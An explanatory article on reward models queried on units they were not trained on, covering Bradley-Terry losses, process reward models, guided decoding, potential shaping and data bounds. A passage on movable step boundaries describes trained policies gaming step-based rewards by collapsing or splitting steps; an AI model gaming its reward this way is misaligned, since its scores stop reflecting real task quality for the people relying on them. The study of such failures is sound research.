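# Reward models trained on one unit and queried on another: episodes, responses, steps and tokens

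## What does it mean to train a reward model on one unit and query it on another?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a piece of behaviour and returns a number for how good it is. Researchers build them because nobody knows how to write many goals as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A person watching can tell whether it has succeeded, but there is no obvious way to compute success from the robot's sensor readings. Paying the person to score everything the robot does would cost too much, since such systems learn from hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So people judge a small sample, a neural network learns to predict their judgements, and the network's scores replace theirs for the rest of training.

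Each of those judgements covers a piece of behaviour of a certain size, called its unit. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A run of tokens may form a step, such as one line of working in a mathematical solution, and the steps together form a response. The part of the response written so far is called a prefix. In robotics and video games, the smallest unit is the time step, which is one observation followed by one action. A short run of time steps is called a segment, and a run from start to finish is called an episode.

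Querying a reward model means giving it a unit and reading the score it returns. The network accepts almost any input, so a model trained on judgements of complete answers also returns a score for half an answer, or for just the first three words. That score may not mean anything, because the training data included no judgements of partial answers.

### From comparisons to scores

People usually compare rather than grade. A labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard way to turn such picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out as follows. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

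P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the network scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A is about 0.82. If the labeller picked A, the loss is 0.20 and training changes the scores little. If the labeller picked B, the loss is 1.70 and training pushes A's score down relative to B's. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability and losses, because only the gap enters the formula.

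A reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer, which turns the model's internal state at the last token into the score. Training on a comparison between two 300-token answers therefore uses only two numbers, one from the end of each answer. The same layer can produce a number at each of the other 299 positions in each answer, but *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) points out that standard training discards them.

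Christiano and colleagues applied the same loss to movement. Their labellers watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. The network assigned a reward to every time step, and the loss compared the two clips' summed rewards.

### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model, in the broad sense used by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, learns from labels on complete responses. The label may be a preference or, in mathematics, a record of whether the final answer is right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reserves the term for a model that predicts at every token whether the response will end in a correct answer, and whose training copies the final label onto all the tokens. The distinction matters when someone queries the model partway through a response, because a Bradley-Terry model has been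 trained to score only complete responses. The narrower design has been trained at intermediate points, though its label does not record where the reasoning went wrong.

A process reward model scores each step of a response. Its labels are placed at the step boundaries, and the loss typically skips the tokens in between. Liu and colleagues distinguish labels that mark whether a step is correct in itself from labels that estimate the chance that a solution continuing from that point reaches the right answer. Developers make this estimate by having a language model finish the solution many times from that point and counting the successes. A correct step that doesn't help solve the problem may score high on correctness but low on the estimated chance of success.

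The phrase "step score" is a little misleading. A language model processes text from left to right, so its output at the end of step three depends on the prompt and all three steps. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats the score as the probability that the final answer is correct, given everything written so far. To isolate what one part contributed, one has to subtract the score before it from the score after it, as *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) does for sentences.

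### What people do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is to pick among finished answers. A language model writes, say, sixteen responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

A more ambitious use is to train a policy, the system that chooses the next action in each situation. For a language model, the action is the next token and the situation is the prompt plus the prefix. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its expected return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. Two other quantities are used to assign credit to actions. The value function gives the expected return if the policy continues from a given point, and the advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action at that point. Suppose a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong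 one 0, and the policy finishes correctly from its current prefix 60% of the time, so the value is 0.6. If the policy writes one more step and its success rate falls to 40%, that step has an advantage of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and training makes it less likely, even though the step itself received no reward.

Reward models can also steer generation without updating the policy. In reward-guided decoding, the language model proposes several continuations of an unfinished response, the reward model scores them, and the procedure favours those with higher scores. The continuations may be single tokens, sentences or reasoning steps. The reward model usually has to score prefixes, since the complete response does not exist yet.

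A reward model trained on finished answers and used to choose among finished answers is queried on the same unit it was trained on. The trained and queried units differ when the labels cover large units and the queries cover small ones, when a rule combines scores for small units into one score for a large unit, or when the policy determines where a unit begins and ends.

### Labels on large units, queries on small ones

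Guided decoding is the plainest example. ARGS, an early method, scored each candidate token by passing the unfinished response to a reward model trained on complete ones. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) object that this leads to errors, and *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that Bradley-Terry training on full sequences can leave the scores of partial ones arbitrary. Other methods avoid the mismatch by scoring only complete responses, but they must finish a response for every candidate token.

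In control tasks, the network of Christiano and colleagues is designed to produce a reward for each time step, and the policy trains on those rewards. But no labeller judged individual time steps. The reward for a single step rests on the assumption that a clip's worth is the sum of the worth of its steps.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) derives process rewards for reasoning steps from a reward on whole responses, without any step labels. The response's score is an implicit reward, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that a trained language model gives the response and the probability that a reference model gives it. This logarithm is a sum over tokens, so it can be split into portions for steps or single tokens.

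A reward model can also be queried partway through a step. In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) have a language model write only the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of each candidate step, score these fragments with a process reward model, and drop the weak candidates before completing the others. This saves computation, but it relies on the hypothesis that a fragment's score predicts the score of the finished step.

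### Labels on small units, one score for the whole

In the opposite direction, a model trained on steps is used to score complete solutions. Each query concerns the unit the model was trained on, but the step scores must then be combined, and the ranking can depend on how. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the mean of the step scores, their minimum, and a weighted sum that favours later steps as ways to rank solutions with a process reward model. If one solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, and another has 0.75 at all four steps, the mean favours the first, 0.80 to 0.75, while the minimum favours the second, 0.75 to 0.50. Even perfect step labels would not settle which ranking is right, because they don't specify how much one weak step should lower a solution's score.

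Summing scores also makes the total depend on length. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* that when the scores are all positive, a longer text tends to get a higher total. This suits the task of keeping a robot walking as long as possible, but not the task of writing summaries.

| Case | Unit trained on | Unit queried | Example |
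|---|---|---|---|
| Segment to time step | Clips of one or two seconds, in pairs | Each time step | Training control policies (Christiano and colleagues) |
| Response to token | Complete responses | The prefix ending in each candidate token | Guided decoding with ARGS, which Xu and colleagues criticise |
| Response to step | Complete responses | Each reasoning step | Implicit rewards (*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*) |
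| Step to whole solution | Single steps | A complete solution, through a mean, minimum or sum | Ranking finished solutions (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*) |
| Step to part of a step | Finished steps | The first 32 to 128 tokens of a step | Early rejection in search (Cheshmi and colleagues) |

### Units whose boundaries the policy can move

A language model's vocabulary defines its tokens, and an end marker defines where a response stops, but nothing comparable defines a step. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls defining a step "a non-trivial decision", and Liu and colleagues list different ways to divide the text, including merging adjacent steps and cutting according to the model's confidence. Many systems cut at a visible mark such as a line break or a heading. The policy writes those marks, so training it on step scores can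 change how its text is divided into steps.

Training can change how a policy divides its responses into steps. *ExpRL* (2026) split responses at headings, which appeared in 98.3% of the original model's responses. After training, a large share of responses had one step or none, though a run with another model and other settings kept a broader spread of step counts. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports policies that split simple operations into needless steps under one reward rule and collapsed to a single step under another. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a policy that learned to put everything into one very long step.

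*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a process reward model as any function that splits a response into steps and assigns a reward to each, with an outcome reward model as the trivial case of only one step. By this definition, when a policy collapses to writing its whole solution as one step, its process reward model is being used as an outcome reward model, which the step labels did not train it to be. The unit changes even though no developer chose a new one or edited any code.

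### Sparse reward is a different difficulty

Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for turning a language model into a helpful assistant, joins a response-level reward model to an algorithm that works token by token. It looks like one more row for the table, but it keeps the two units equal. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, write out the reward that standard implementations of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm most often used, give to each token of a response with H tokens:

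- for tokens 1 to H − 1: −β log(π / π_ref)
- for token H: r(prompt, response) − β log(π / π_ref)

π is the probability the policy gives the token, π_ref is the probability under a reference model, usually the policy before this stage of training, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from that model. Computing the penalty requires no reward model. The learned score r enters only once, at the last token, when the response is complete. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes the same arrangement.

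Practitioners take care to query a reward model on the same unit it was trained on. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reads the reward only at the end-of-response token and says most values at other positions are not valid. PPO training does not use the score of a response that lacks that token.

Credit assignment, which means working out which of several hundred tokens were responsible for the single score at the end, remains hard. PPO trains a separate value function to estimate the return from each prefix, while some simpler algorithms give every token in the response the same advantage. According to Yang and colleagues, feedback that arrives only at the end makes training updates more variable and requires more samples for the same progress. More samples reduce this sparse-reward problem because the noise averages out, but they do not correct a reward model that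 scores a prefix wrongly. The model returns the same wrong score every time, so a search or training run that maximises the score will drift towards the prefixes the model overrates.

The literature uses "granularity mismatch" for both problems. Yang and colleagues used the phrase in 2023 to mean that preferences cover whole sequences while training losses apply to tokens, which they likened to delayed feedback. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* uses it the same way, as does *SAPO* (2026), which studies systems that recommend products by generating an identifier of several tokens. The training method that *SAPO* criticises rewards exact matches, so it has no learned reward model to query on the wrong unit.

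Reward models have scored units that no labeller judged since at least 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used comparisons of clips. Xu and colleagues identified this as a source of error in guided decoding in 2024. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) credits them with identifying the problem and uses the term "granularity mismatch" for outcome reward models that score unfinished text.

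## Why does a correct ranking of wholes leave the scores of the parts open?

Enough comparisons can determine how good whole trajectories are relative to one another. A trajectory is a run of states and actions, either a complete episode or a clip from one. In the usual set-up, each trajectory has a single underlying score, and Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, say the only ambiguity that then remains is a constant added to every score. The scores of the individual steps are much less certain, because two reward models can agree on every trajectory while disagreeing about every step inside it.

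Two mechanisms produce this result, and papers often conflate them. An additive model scores each step and adds up the scores, as the network of Christiano and colleagues does with time steps. Every step score affects the training loss, but only through the sum. An end-scored model, such as the usual reward model for text, produces one score after the last token, and its loss does not include the scores of prefixes.

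### Many ways to divide one sum

Suppose a labeller prefers clip A to clip B. Each clip has three steps, and an additive model gives the clips totals of 6 and 3. Here are two of the many ways to reach those totals:

| Division | Steps of clip A | Steps of clip B | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 6 and 3 |
| Uneven | 6, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 3 | 6 and 3 |

The gap is 3 in both rows, so the loss is the same, but a policy trained on the step scores learns different behaviour from each row. If it copies recorded actions in proportion to their scores, the even division makes it favour every action in clip A. The uneven division makes it copy A's first action and B's last one, and ignore A's second and third.

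A policy that plans for the highest total can go wrong too. Suppose the robot can begin as in clip A and finish with the last step of clip B. The even division gives this mixture 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, which is less than the 6 for clip A. The uneven division gives it 6 + 0 + 3 = 9. Under the uneven division, the policy will therefore prefer the mixture to clip A, although no labeller has seen it and its last action comes from the clip that the labeller rejected.

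In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) illustrate the same ambiguity with five-step clips that have equal totals but very different step scores. They say this ambiguity makes training signals unreliable in methods that learn from clips and then use the scores of single steps.

The label does not favour either division, so other factors determine which one the model learns. The derivative of the loss with respect to each step score is the same for every step of a clip, because each score adds to the total in the same way. If the step scores were separate numbers that all began at zero, training would raise the scores of A's three steps equally and lower those of B's three steps equally, even if a single step had decided the labeller's preference. In a real network, the division also depends on the starting weights, the architecture and the other clips in the data.

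Shorter clips leave fewer ways to divide a total score among steps, and in a clip of one step the total is that step's score. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that comparing full trajectories may cause credit assignment problems that shorter segments resolve. But a single step gives people too little context to judge reliably, as Taranovic and colleagues point out.

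### Prefixes that never enter the loss

An end-scored model has no total to divide, and the derivative of its loss with respect to a prefix's score is zero.

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* proves in Theorem 1 that a reward model minimising the Bradley-Terry loss on full sequences may assign any real number to a partial sequence. The proof writes the score of any sequence, partial or full, as the sum of its token scores. Preferences over full sequences determine only the sums for full sequences. There are then more unknowns than equations, so the scores of partial sequences can take any value.

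The two mechanisms are easy to confuse because this proof also uses the sums of an additive model, but its sums imply nothing about how the network computes its score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows in general form that subtracting each prefix's score from the next one turns any score for a whole response into a sum. If the successive prefixes of a four-token response score 1, 2, 2.5 and 3, the token scores are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If the prefixes score −5, 8, 1 and 3, the token scores are −5, 13, −7 and 2. Both sets of token scores add up to 3, the only one of these numbers that entered the loss.

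The theorem's extreme case is a model that gives zero to every prefix and the full score at the last token. Such a model can fit the preferences as well as any other. Its effect on guided decoding follows from the rule that ARGS uses to score a candidate token:

log π_ref(token) + β · r(prefix ending in that token)

π_ref is the token's probability under the frozen language model, and β here sets the weight of the reward. If the decoder samples from these scores, a token's chance is proportional to π_ref · e^(βr). Say two candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and β is 1. If both prefixes score 0, the probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4. If the second prefix scored 1 instead, its probability would rise to about 0.64. With zeros everywhere, the decoder follows the language model's own probabilities until the last token, when almost nothing is left to decide. The decoding is unguided,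 although a reward model has scored every candidate.

Any other constant would have the same effect as zero. Unequal arbitrary scores are worse, because they change the text in ways unrelated to the quality of the finished response.

The theorem treats each prefix score as a free variable, but a real network uses the same weights to score prefixes and complete responses. A prefix that stops at the end of a sentence can look much like a short answer, so the network may well score it sensibly. The theorem therefore shows how a reward model could score prefixes, but we need experiments to find out how badly trained models score them.

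The researchers who proved the theorem also ran a small check. They took 40 pairs of summaries, left a quarter of the pairs whole and cut the rest to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people picked the more promising summary in each pair. A reward model trained on full sequences agreed with the two people on 80% of the whole pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones, which is about chance. With about ten pairs at each length, these figures are rough. The researchers concede that people find unfinished text hard to compare, so unreliable human choices may explain part of the disagreement.

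### When overlapping clips settle the step scores

More data can remove the ambiguity of an additive model, provided that a step gets the same score wherever it appears. For example, a labeller could compare clip A with a new clip made of A's first two steps and B's last step. The two shared steps cancel, so the gap between the clips' total scores is the score of A's last step minus the score of B's. Under the even division the gap is 2 − 1 = 1, so the labeller should prefer clip A about 73% of the time. Under the uneven division it is 0 − 3 = −3, and the figure should be about 5%. Repeated judgements of this pair would rule out at least one of the two divisions.

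Recorded behaviour contains few pairs that differ in a single step, since a different action usually leads to a different state and so to different later steps. Such pairs are not essential, because each comparison constrains the difference between two sums of step scores, and comparisons of many overlapping clips can together provide the same information. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a favourable case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of p known features. A suitable set of p + 1 trajectories can then, in principle, determine the reward for all trajectories. In practice, it is usually unknown whether the reward has this form, so the paper recommends far more comparisons.

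Some common designs don't meet the condition that a step shared by two clips has the same score in both. Taranovic and colleagues test one network that scores each state-action pair on its own, so a shared step cancels when two clips are compared. Their other network is a Transformer, which processes the whole clip before it scores the steps. It can give the same step different scores in two clips, so overlap between clips does less to determine the scores of individual steps.

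Overlap helps even less for text. Two responses may share an opening, but after the first difference, every token has a different context. The loss never includes the score of the shared opening, however many complete responses are compared. More comparisons can improve prefix scores only indirectly, through what the network generalises from complete responses.

### Potential shaping

In the additive example, labellers could compare all eight clips that take each of their three steps from either A or B. Their answers would determine how much better A's step is than B's at each position, but not how the credit divides between positions. Raising both first steps by 1 and lowering both second steps by 1 changes the even division to (3, 1, 2) for clip A and (2, 0, 1) for clip B, but leaves all eight totals the same. This ambiguity doesn't affect a policy's choice between A's step and B's, because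 A's step is still better by 1 at every position.

The change is an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, analysed. Let s be a state, a an action and s′ the state that follows. A potential function Φ assigns a number to every state, with zero for states that end the episode. Shaping replaces the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

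where γ is the discount rate, a number no greater than 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. In the example γ is 1, and Φ is 1 for the states between the first and second steps and 0 elsewhere.

Over a complete episode, the intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only the potential of the starting state. The return of every episode from that state therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(start), so the best episode stays the best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) confirm in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the advantage of every action also stays the same. Wiewiora (2011) gives another explanation for why shaping is harmless. If a learner keeps an estimate of the return from each action, shaping produces the same updates as starting with different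 estimates.

Ng and his co-authors prove that any change other than potential shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless one knows more about the environment. They trace some well-known failures of hand-designed rewards to such changes. Suppose a designer adds 1 whenever a robot moves a metre closer to a door and nothing when it moves away. Walking back and forth then earns 1 on every round trip. A potential based on distance would subtract the 1 when the robot moved away, so the round trip would earn nothing.

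### What each kind of comparison cannot detect

Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to a reward function leave each of two kinds of comparison unaffected, assuming unlimited data. The comparisons are either noiseless, where the labeller always prefers the trajectory with the higher return, or noisy, where the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry formula and makes more mistakes when the returns are close.

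| What labellers compare | Changes they cannot detect | Optimal policy preserved? |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of any length, with noise | Changes to the rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Complete episodes, with noise | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state; changes to the rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Clips of any length, without noise | Multiplication by a positive number; changes to impossible steps; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of step rewards and keeps zero at zero | Not always |
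| Complete episodes, without noise | At least potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number and changes to unreachable steps; the full list is unknown | Not always |
| Gambles between complete episodes | Potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number and changes to unreachable steps | Yes |

Clips are more informative than episodes because potential shaping changes a clip's total by an amount that depends on both of its ends, so comparing clips with different ends can reveal the change. Skalse and colleagues' proof also uses a comparison between a single step and an empty clip. If the labeller prefers the step with probability P and the noise follows the standard formula, the step's reward is log(P / (1 − P)). A probability of 0.88 gives a reward of about 2.

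However, labellers normally see two clips of equal length, and Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on clip length for future work. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) identify one effect in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Comparisons of equal-length clips cannot reveal a constant added to every step's reward, and such a constant is harmless only if all trajectories from a given state have the same length.

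Noisy labels are more informative than perfect ones because the error rate reveals how far apart two trajectories are, while noiseless choices reveal only their order. Knox and colleagues give an example with a safe action worth 0 and a risky action that yields either a win of 11 or a loss of 10 with equal probability. The risky action is better because it is worth 0.5 on average. If the win is 9 instead of 11, the average falls to −0.5 and the safe action is better. A noiseless labeller who compares outcomes ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases.

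In theory, noise in the labeller's choices distinguishes the two cases. A labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry formula would choose the safe result over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons when the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 when it is 9. No realistic dataset repeats one comparison often enough to show this difference. Asking the labeller to compare the gamble with the safe result would distinguish the cases directly, which is why gambles have their own row in the table.

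Knox and colleagues also construct a deterministic case in which the ambiguity comes from the length of the clips. For example, using numbers that fit their construction, suppose a robot can leave a room directly, with a penalty of 4, or by a detour of two steps. The detour is better if each of its steps has a penalty of 1, for a total of 2, but worse if each has a penalty of 3, for a total of 6. A noiseless labeller who compares single steps prefers a detour step to the direct exit in both cases, so a correct ranking of the steps doesn't determine which route is better.

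Even the reassuring rows of the table apply only to the environment in which the labellers made their comparisons, because a new environment can make previously unreachable steps reachable. They also require people to choose as the formula assumes, and Skalse and colleagues think people are unlikely to do so perfectly.

### Why a harmless change can mislead a decoder

Arbitrary prefix scores can leave guided decoding without any guidance, even though they look harmless by the standards of this table. Comparing complete responses means comparing complete episodes, and changing the score of a prefix amounts to changing its potential, so the best complete response remains the best.

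The two results are compatible because the shaping theorem covers policies that maximise total reward over the whole episode, while a token-by-token decoder acts on the score of the prefix it has just reached. Suppose a response can open with word X or word Y, and the language model gives both the same probability. The best response that starts with X scores 3, and the best that starts with Y scores 1. A reward model that ranks complete responses correctly may still score the prefix X at 0 and the prefix Y at 2. The changes in score add up to 0 + 3 = 3 for X and 2 − 1 = 1 for Y, so a policy that maximises their total chooses X. The decoder compares only the prefix scores, 0 and 2, so it favours Y and can then reach a final score of at most 1.

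Similarly, reinforcement learning that counts all later rewards tolerates potential shaping, but a control method that weights each recorded action by the score of its own step does not. Counting later rewards does not protect against other errors in dividing a score among steps. The uneven division of the scores for clips A and B misled even a policy that planned for the highest total, because when the robot can mix the steps freely, no potential function can turn the even division into the uneven one.

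## How much data does it take to learn step rewards from labels on whole trajectories?

Comparing many overlapping clips can resolve most of the ambiguity in an additive model's step scores. The number of labelled trajectories needed depends largely on how closely the recorded behaviour resembles the behaviour to be evaluated. Theorists call this resemblance "coverage" and measure it with a concentrability coefficient.

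### Coverage per step and per trajectory

Suppose a robot walks through a row of 20 rooms and leaves each one by a red or a blue door. The training data comes from a policy that chooses each door by a coin toss. The task is to evaluate a target policy that always chooses the red door.

The per-step coefficient compares how often the two policies take each action in each state, and keeps the largest ratio:

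C_step = max P_target(state, action) / P_recorded(state, action).

The target policy takes each red door with probability 1 and the recording policy with probability 1/2, so C_step is 2. The per-trajectory coefficient, C_traj, is the same ratio for whole trajectories. The all-red walk has probability 1 under the target policy and 1/2²⁰ under the recording policy, so C_traj is 1,048,576. A thousand recorded walks would include each door about 500 times but would almost certainly not include the all-red walk. Either coefficient is infinite if the target policy does something that the recording policy never does.

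If every step had its own label, good coverage per step would be enough, because the learner could average the rewards for each door. With one label per walk, the learner can still make progress if the label is the sum of the step rewards. To find the difference in reward between the red and blue doors in room 5, it can subtract the average total for walks that took the blue door from the average total for walks that took the red one. The rewards from the other 19 rooms average out, but only because the coin tosses are independent. Doing this for every room shows whether the all-red walk is the best, although nobody has recorded it.

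### Data that cover every step and reveal nothing

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, construct data without that independence. Their example reduces to two rooms, each with a red door and a blue door. Half of the walks go through a red door and then a blue one, and the other half go through a blue door and then a red one. Each door appears in half of the walks, so C_step is at most 2 for every policy. The reward is either 1 for each red door and 0 for each blue door, or the reverse.

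| Walk | Recorded? | Total if red doors earn 1 | Total if blue doors earn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Blue, red | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Red, red | No | 2 | 0 |
| Blue, blue | No | 0 | 2 |

The recorded walks tie under both reward functions, so no number of comparisons can show which one is true. The best walk earns 2 under either function, but any policy's expected totals under the two functions add up to 2. Every policy therefore falls at least 1 short of the best under one of them. With labels on single steps, one walk would be enough to identify the true function.

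Zhan and colleagues prove the general version for any trajectory length of two or more steps and any limit C > 1 on C_step. Within that limit, there is a problem on which every learner has an expected shortfall of order min(C − 1, 1), no matter how many comparisons it has. This holds even when the true reward is a sum of step rewards.

Their second lower bound allows rewards for the trajectory as a whole, such as a bonus for choosing red every time. With such rewards, the worst-case shortfall shrinks no faster than √((C_traj − 1)/N), where N is the number of comparisons. If C_traj is one million, reducing the shortfall to 0.1 could take on the order of 100 million comparisons. Their algorithm nearly matches this rate. It keeps all the reward functions that fit the comparisons almost as well as the best one. It then scores each policy by its smallest advantage over a reference, such as the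 recorded behaviour, under any of these functions, and chooses the policy with the highest score.

### Why labels on totals can be enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. They prove that learning from outcome labels takes more data than learning from step labels by at most a polynomial factor in the horizon H, the number of steps. This factor may grow like a fixed power of H, but not like 2^H.

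Their procedure splits the labelled trajectories into two halves. On the first half, the learner fits an additive model by least squares, so that the step scores add up to the recorded totals. The fitted model then fills in step rewards for the second half, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm for recorded data does the rest. For any policy, the gap between its predicted return and its true return is, up to a constant, at most

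H^(3/2) · √(C_step · log(|R|/δ) / N).

N is the number of trajectories, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Returns lie between 0 and 1. For a given accuracy, the data required grow with H³ · C_step, which is 16,000 for the 20 rooms with coin tosses and 128,000 for 40 rooms. Going from 20 rooms to 40 raises C_traj from about a million to about a trillion.

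The main obstacle to such a result is that errors can cancel. If the fitted model overrates one step by 5 and underrates a later step by 5, the total is correct. But a policy that takes the first step and avoids the second would look better than it is by 5. Jia and colleagues limit this risk with their Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma. Let f(τ) be the model's total error on trajectory τ. Then, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

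average of f(τ)² under the target policy ≤ H³ · C_step · average of f(τ)² under the recording policy.

The proof starts from a mid-trajectory state that the recording policy visits often. The lemma assumes that policies are Markov, meaning their choices depend only on the current state, so every route into the state can occur with every route out of it. Suppose two routes in have errors of +5 and −5, two routes out have errors of −5 and +5, and all are equally likely. The four combinations have total errors of 0, 10, −10 and 0, with a mean square of 50, so a model with these errors would fit the totals badly. In general, once the state is given, the variance of the total error is the sum of the variances of the errors before and after that state, so both variances must be small if the model fits the totals well.

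Some states may still have a large variance, but only if the recording policy rarely visits them. If the recording policy is in such a state 0.1% of the time at some step, and C_step is 2, the target policy is in that state at most 0.2% of the time at that step. This comparison applies to each step separately, so the ratios don't multiply along the trajectory.

Errors can remain in the step scores if every route into a state has the same error and every route out cancels it. These errors amount to potential shaping, so the theorem guarantees accurate returns but not accurate step scores.

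### Why the two results are compatible

The assumptions about reward do not explain the difference, because the reward in the two-room example is also a sum over steps. The kind of label does not explain it either, because exact totals would be useless in the two rooms, where every recorded walk earns 1, and Jia and colleagues extend their theorem to Bradley-Terry comparisons.

Differing coverage requirements do not explain the discrepancy between the two results. Jia and colleagues' basic theorem requires the data to cover every policy the learner might choose, while Zhan and colleagues' lower bound requires coverage of only the best one. In the two-room example, C_step is at most 2 for all policies, so the data also meet the stronger requirement.

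Jia and colleagues assume that a Markov policy generated the recorded trajectories, while Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution of trajectories. In the two-room example, the state is just the room, so a Markov policy can't base its second choice of door on its first. If it took each door half the time, a quarter of the walks would be red-red and a quarter blue-blue, and comparisons with those walks would reveal the reward. A single policy that always picks the opposite door second must therefore depend on more than the room. Pooling recordings from two robots, one that always takes red then blue and one that always takes blue then red, would produce the same pattern.

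Including the first door in the state would make the recording policy Markov. But taking a red door after a red door would then be a separate step that never appears in the data, so C_step would be infinite for the all-red policy and the theorem would give no guarantee.

A language model's state includes every token so far, so the last step of a response is exactly as rare as the whole response, and C_step equals C_traj. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models that work token by token, and expect their bounds to help more in areas such as robotics, where different routes can lead to the same state.

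### The price of one label per trajectory

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives more exact polynomial bounds on the number of trajectories needed. Each trajectory has H steps, and each step can earn up to 1, so returns range from 0 to H. With one noisy label per trajectory, a learner needs on the order of H⁴ · C_step/ε² trajectories to come within ε of the best policy. Ren and Xie also prove that some problems require on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories even when C_step is at most 2. The corresponding lower bound for learners that see every step's reward is H³/ε², which is smaller by a factor of H, or 20 for 20-step trajectories.

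Their hardest problem resembles the row of rooms, with one state per step, two actions and no randomness in what follows an action. The additional factor therefore comes from compressing H rewards into one number, not from exploration or poor coverage.

C_step in this result refers only to the best policy. The algorithm achieves this through pessimism, by finding step rewards and value estimates that fit the data but give the current policy the lowest possible value, then improving the policy according to those estimates. Ren and Xie show that the same approach works for comparisons, with the same leading power of H and coverage of only the best policy. They too assume a Markov recording policy, which excludes the two-room example.

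Learning from comparisons can still take a lot of data when returns vary widely. Jia and colleagues' preference bound contains the factor e^(2V), where V is the largest possible return. This factor is about 7 for V = 1 and about 22,000 for V = 5. It arises because labellers rarely prefer the lower of two returns that are far apart, so their choices reveal little about the size of the difference. Ren and Xie treat the comparison model as fixed and put its effect into constants, although returns in their setting can be as large as H.

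Zhan and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the unit from trajectories to actions. If people compare two actions in the same state by their advantages under the best policy, the amount of data needed depends on the range of advantages, which can be much smaller than the range of returns. The data then only has to cover single steps, as long as the best action is rarely only slightly better than the others.

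### When the gap is larger

The polynomial results assume that the total is a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie also consider tasks that succeed only if every step does, such as a proof, where one wrong line invalidates the whole. In the row of 20 rooms, suppose each room has one correct door and a walk earns 1 only if it takes the correct door every time. Choosing doors by coin toss succeeds about once in a million walks, so almost every label is 0. Their bound implies that some problem of this kind requires more than 262,000 trajectories (2¹⁸) to bring the expected shortfall below 1/8, even though C_step is at most 2. Labels on single steps would reveal each correct door after a few walks.

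This data requirement is exponential because success is rare, and a single successful walk would reveal all the correct doors. The requirement therefore applies most directly to problems that the recording policy almost never solves. Ren and Xie also cite a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues, who found an exponential gap between outcome and step labels for learners that collect their own data.

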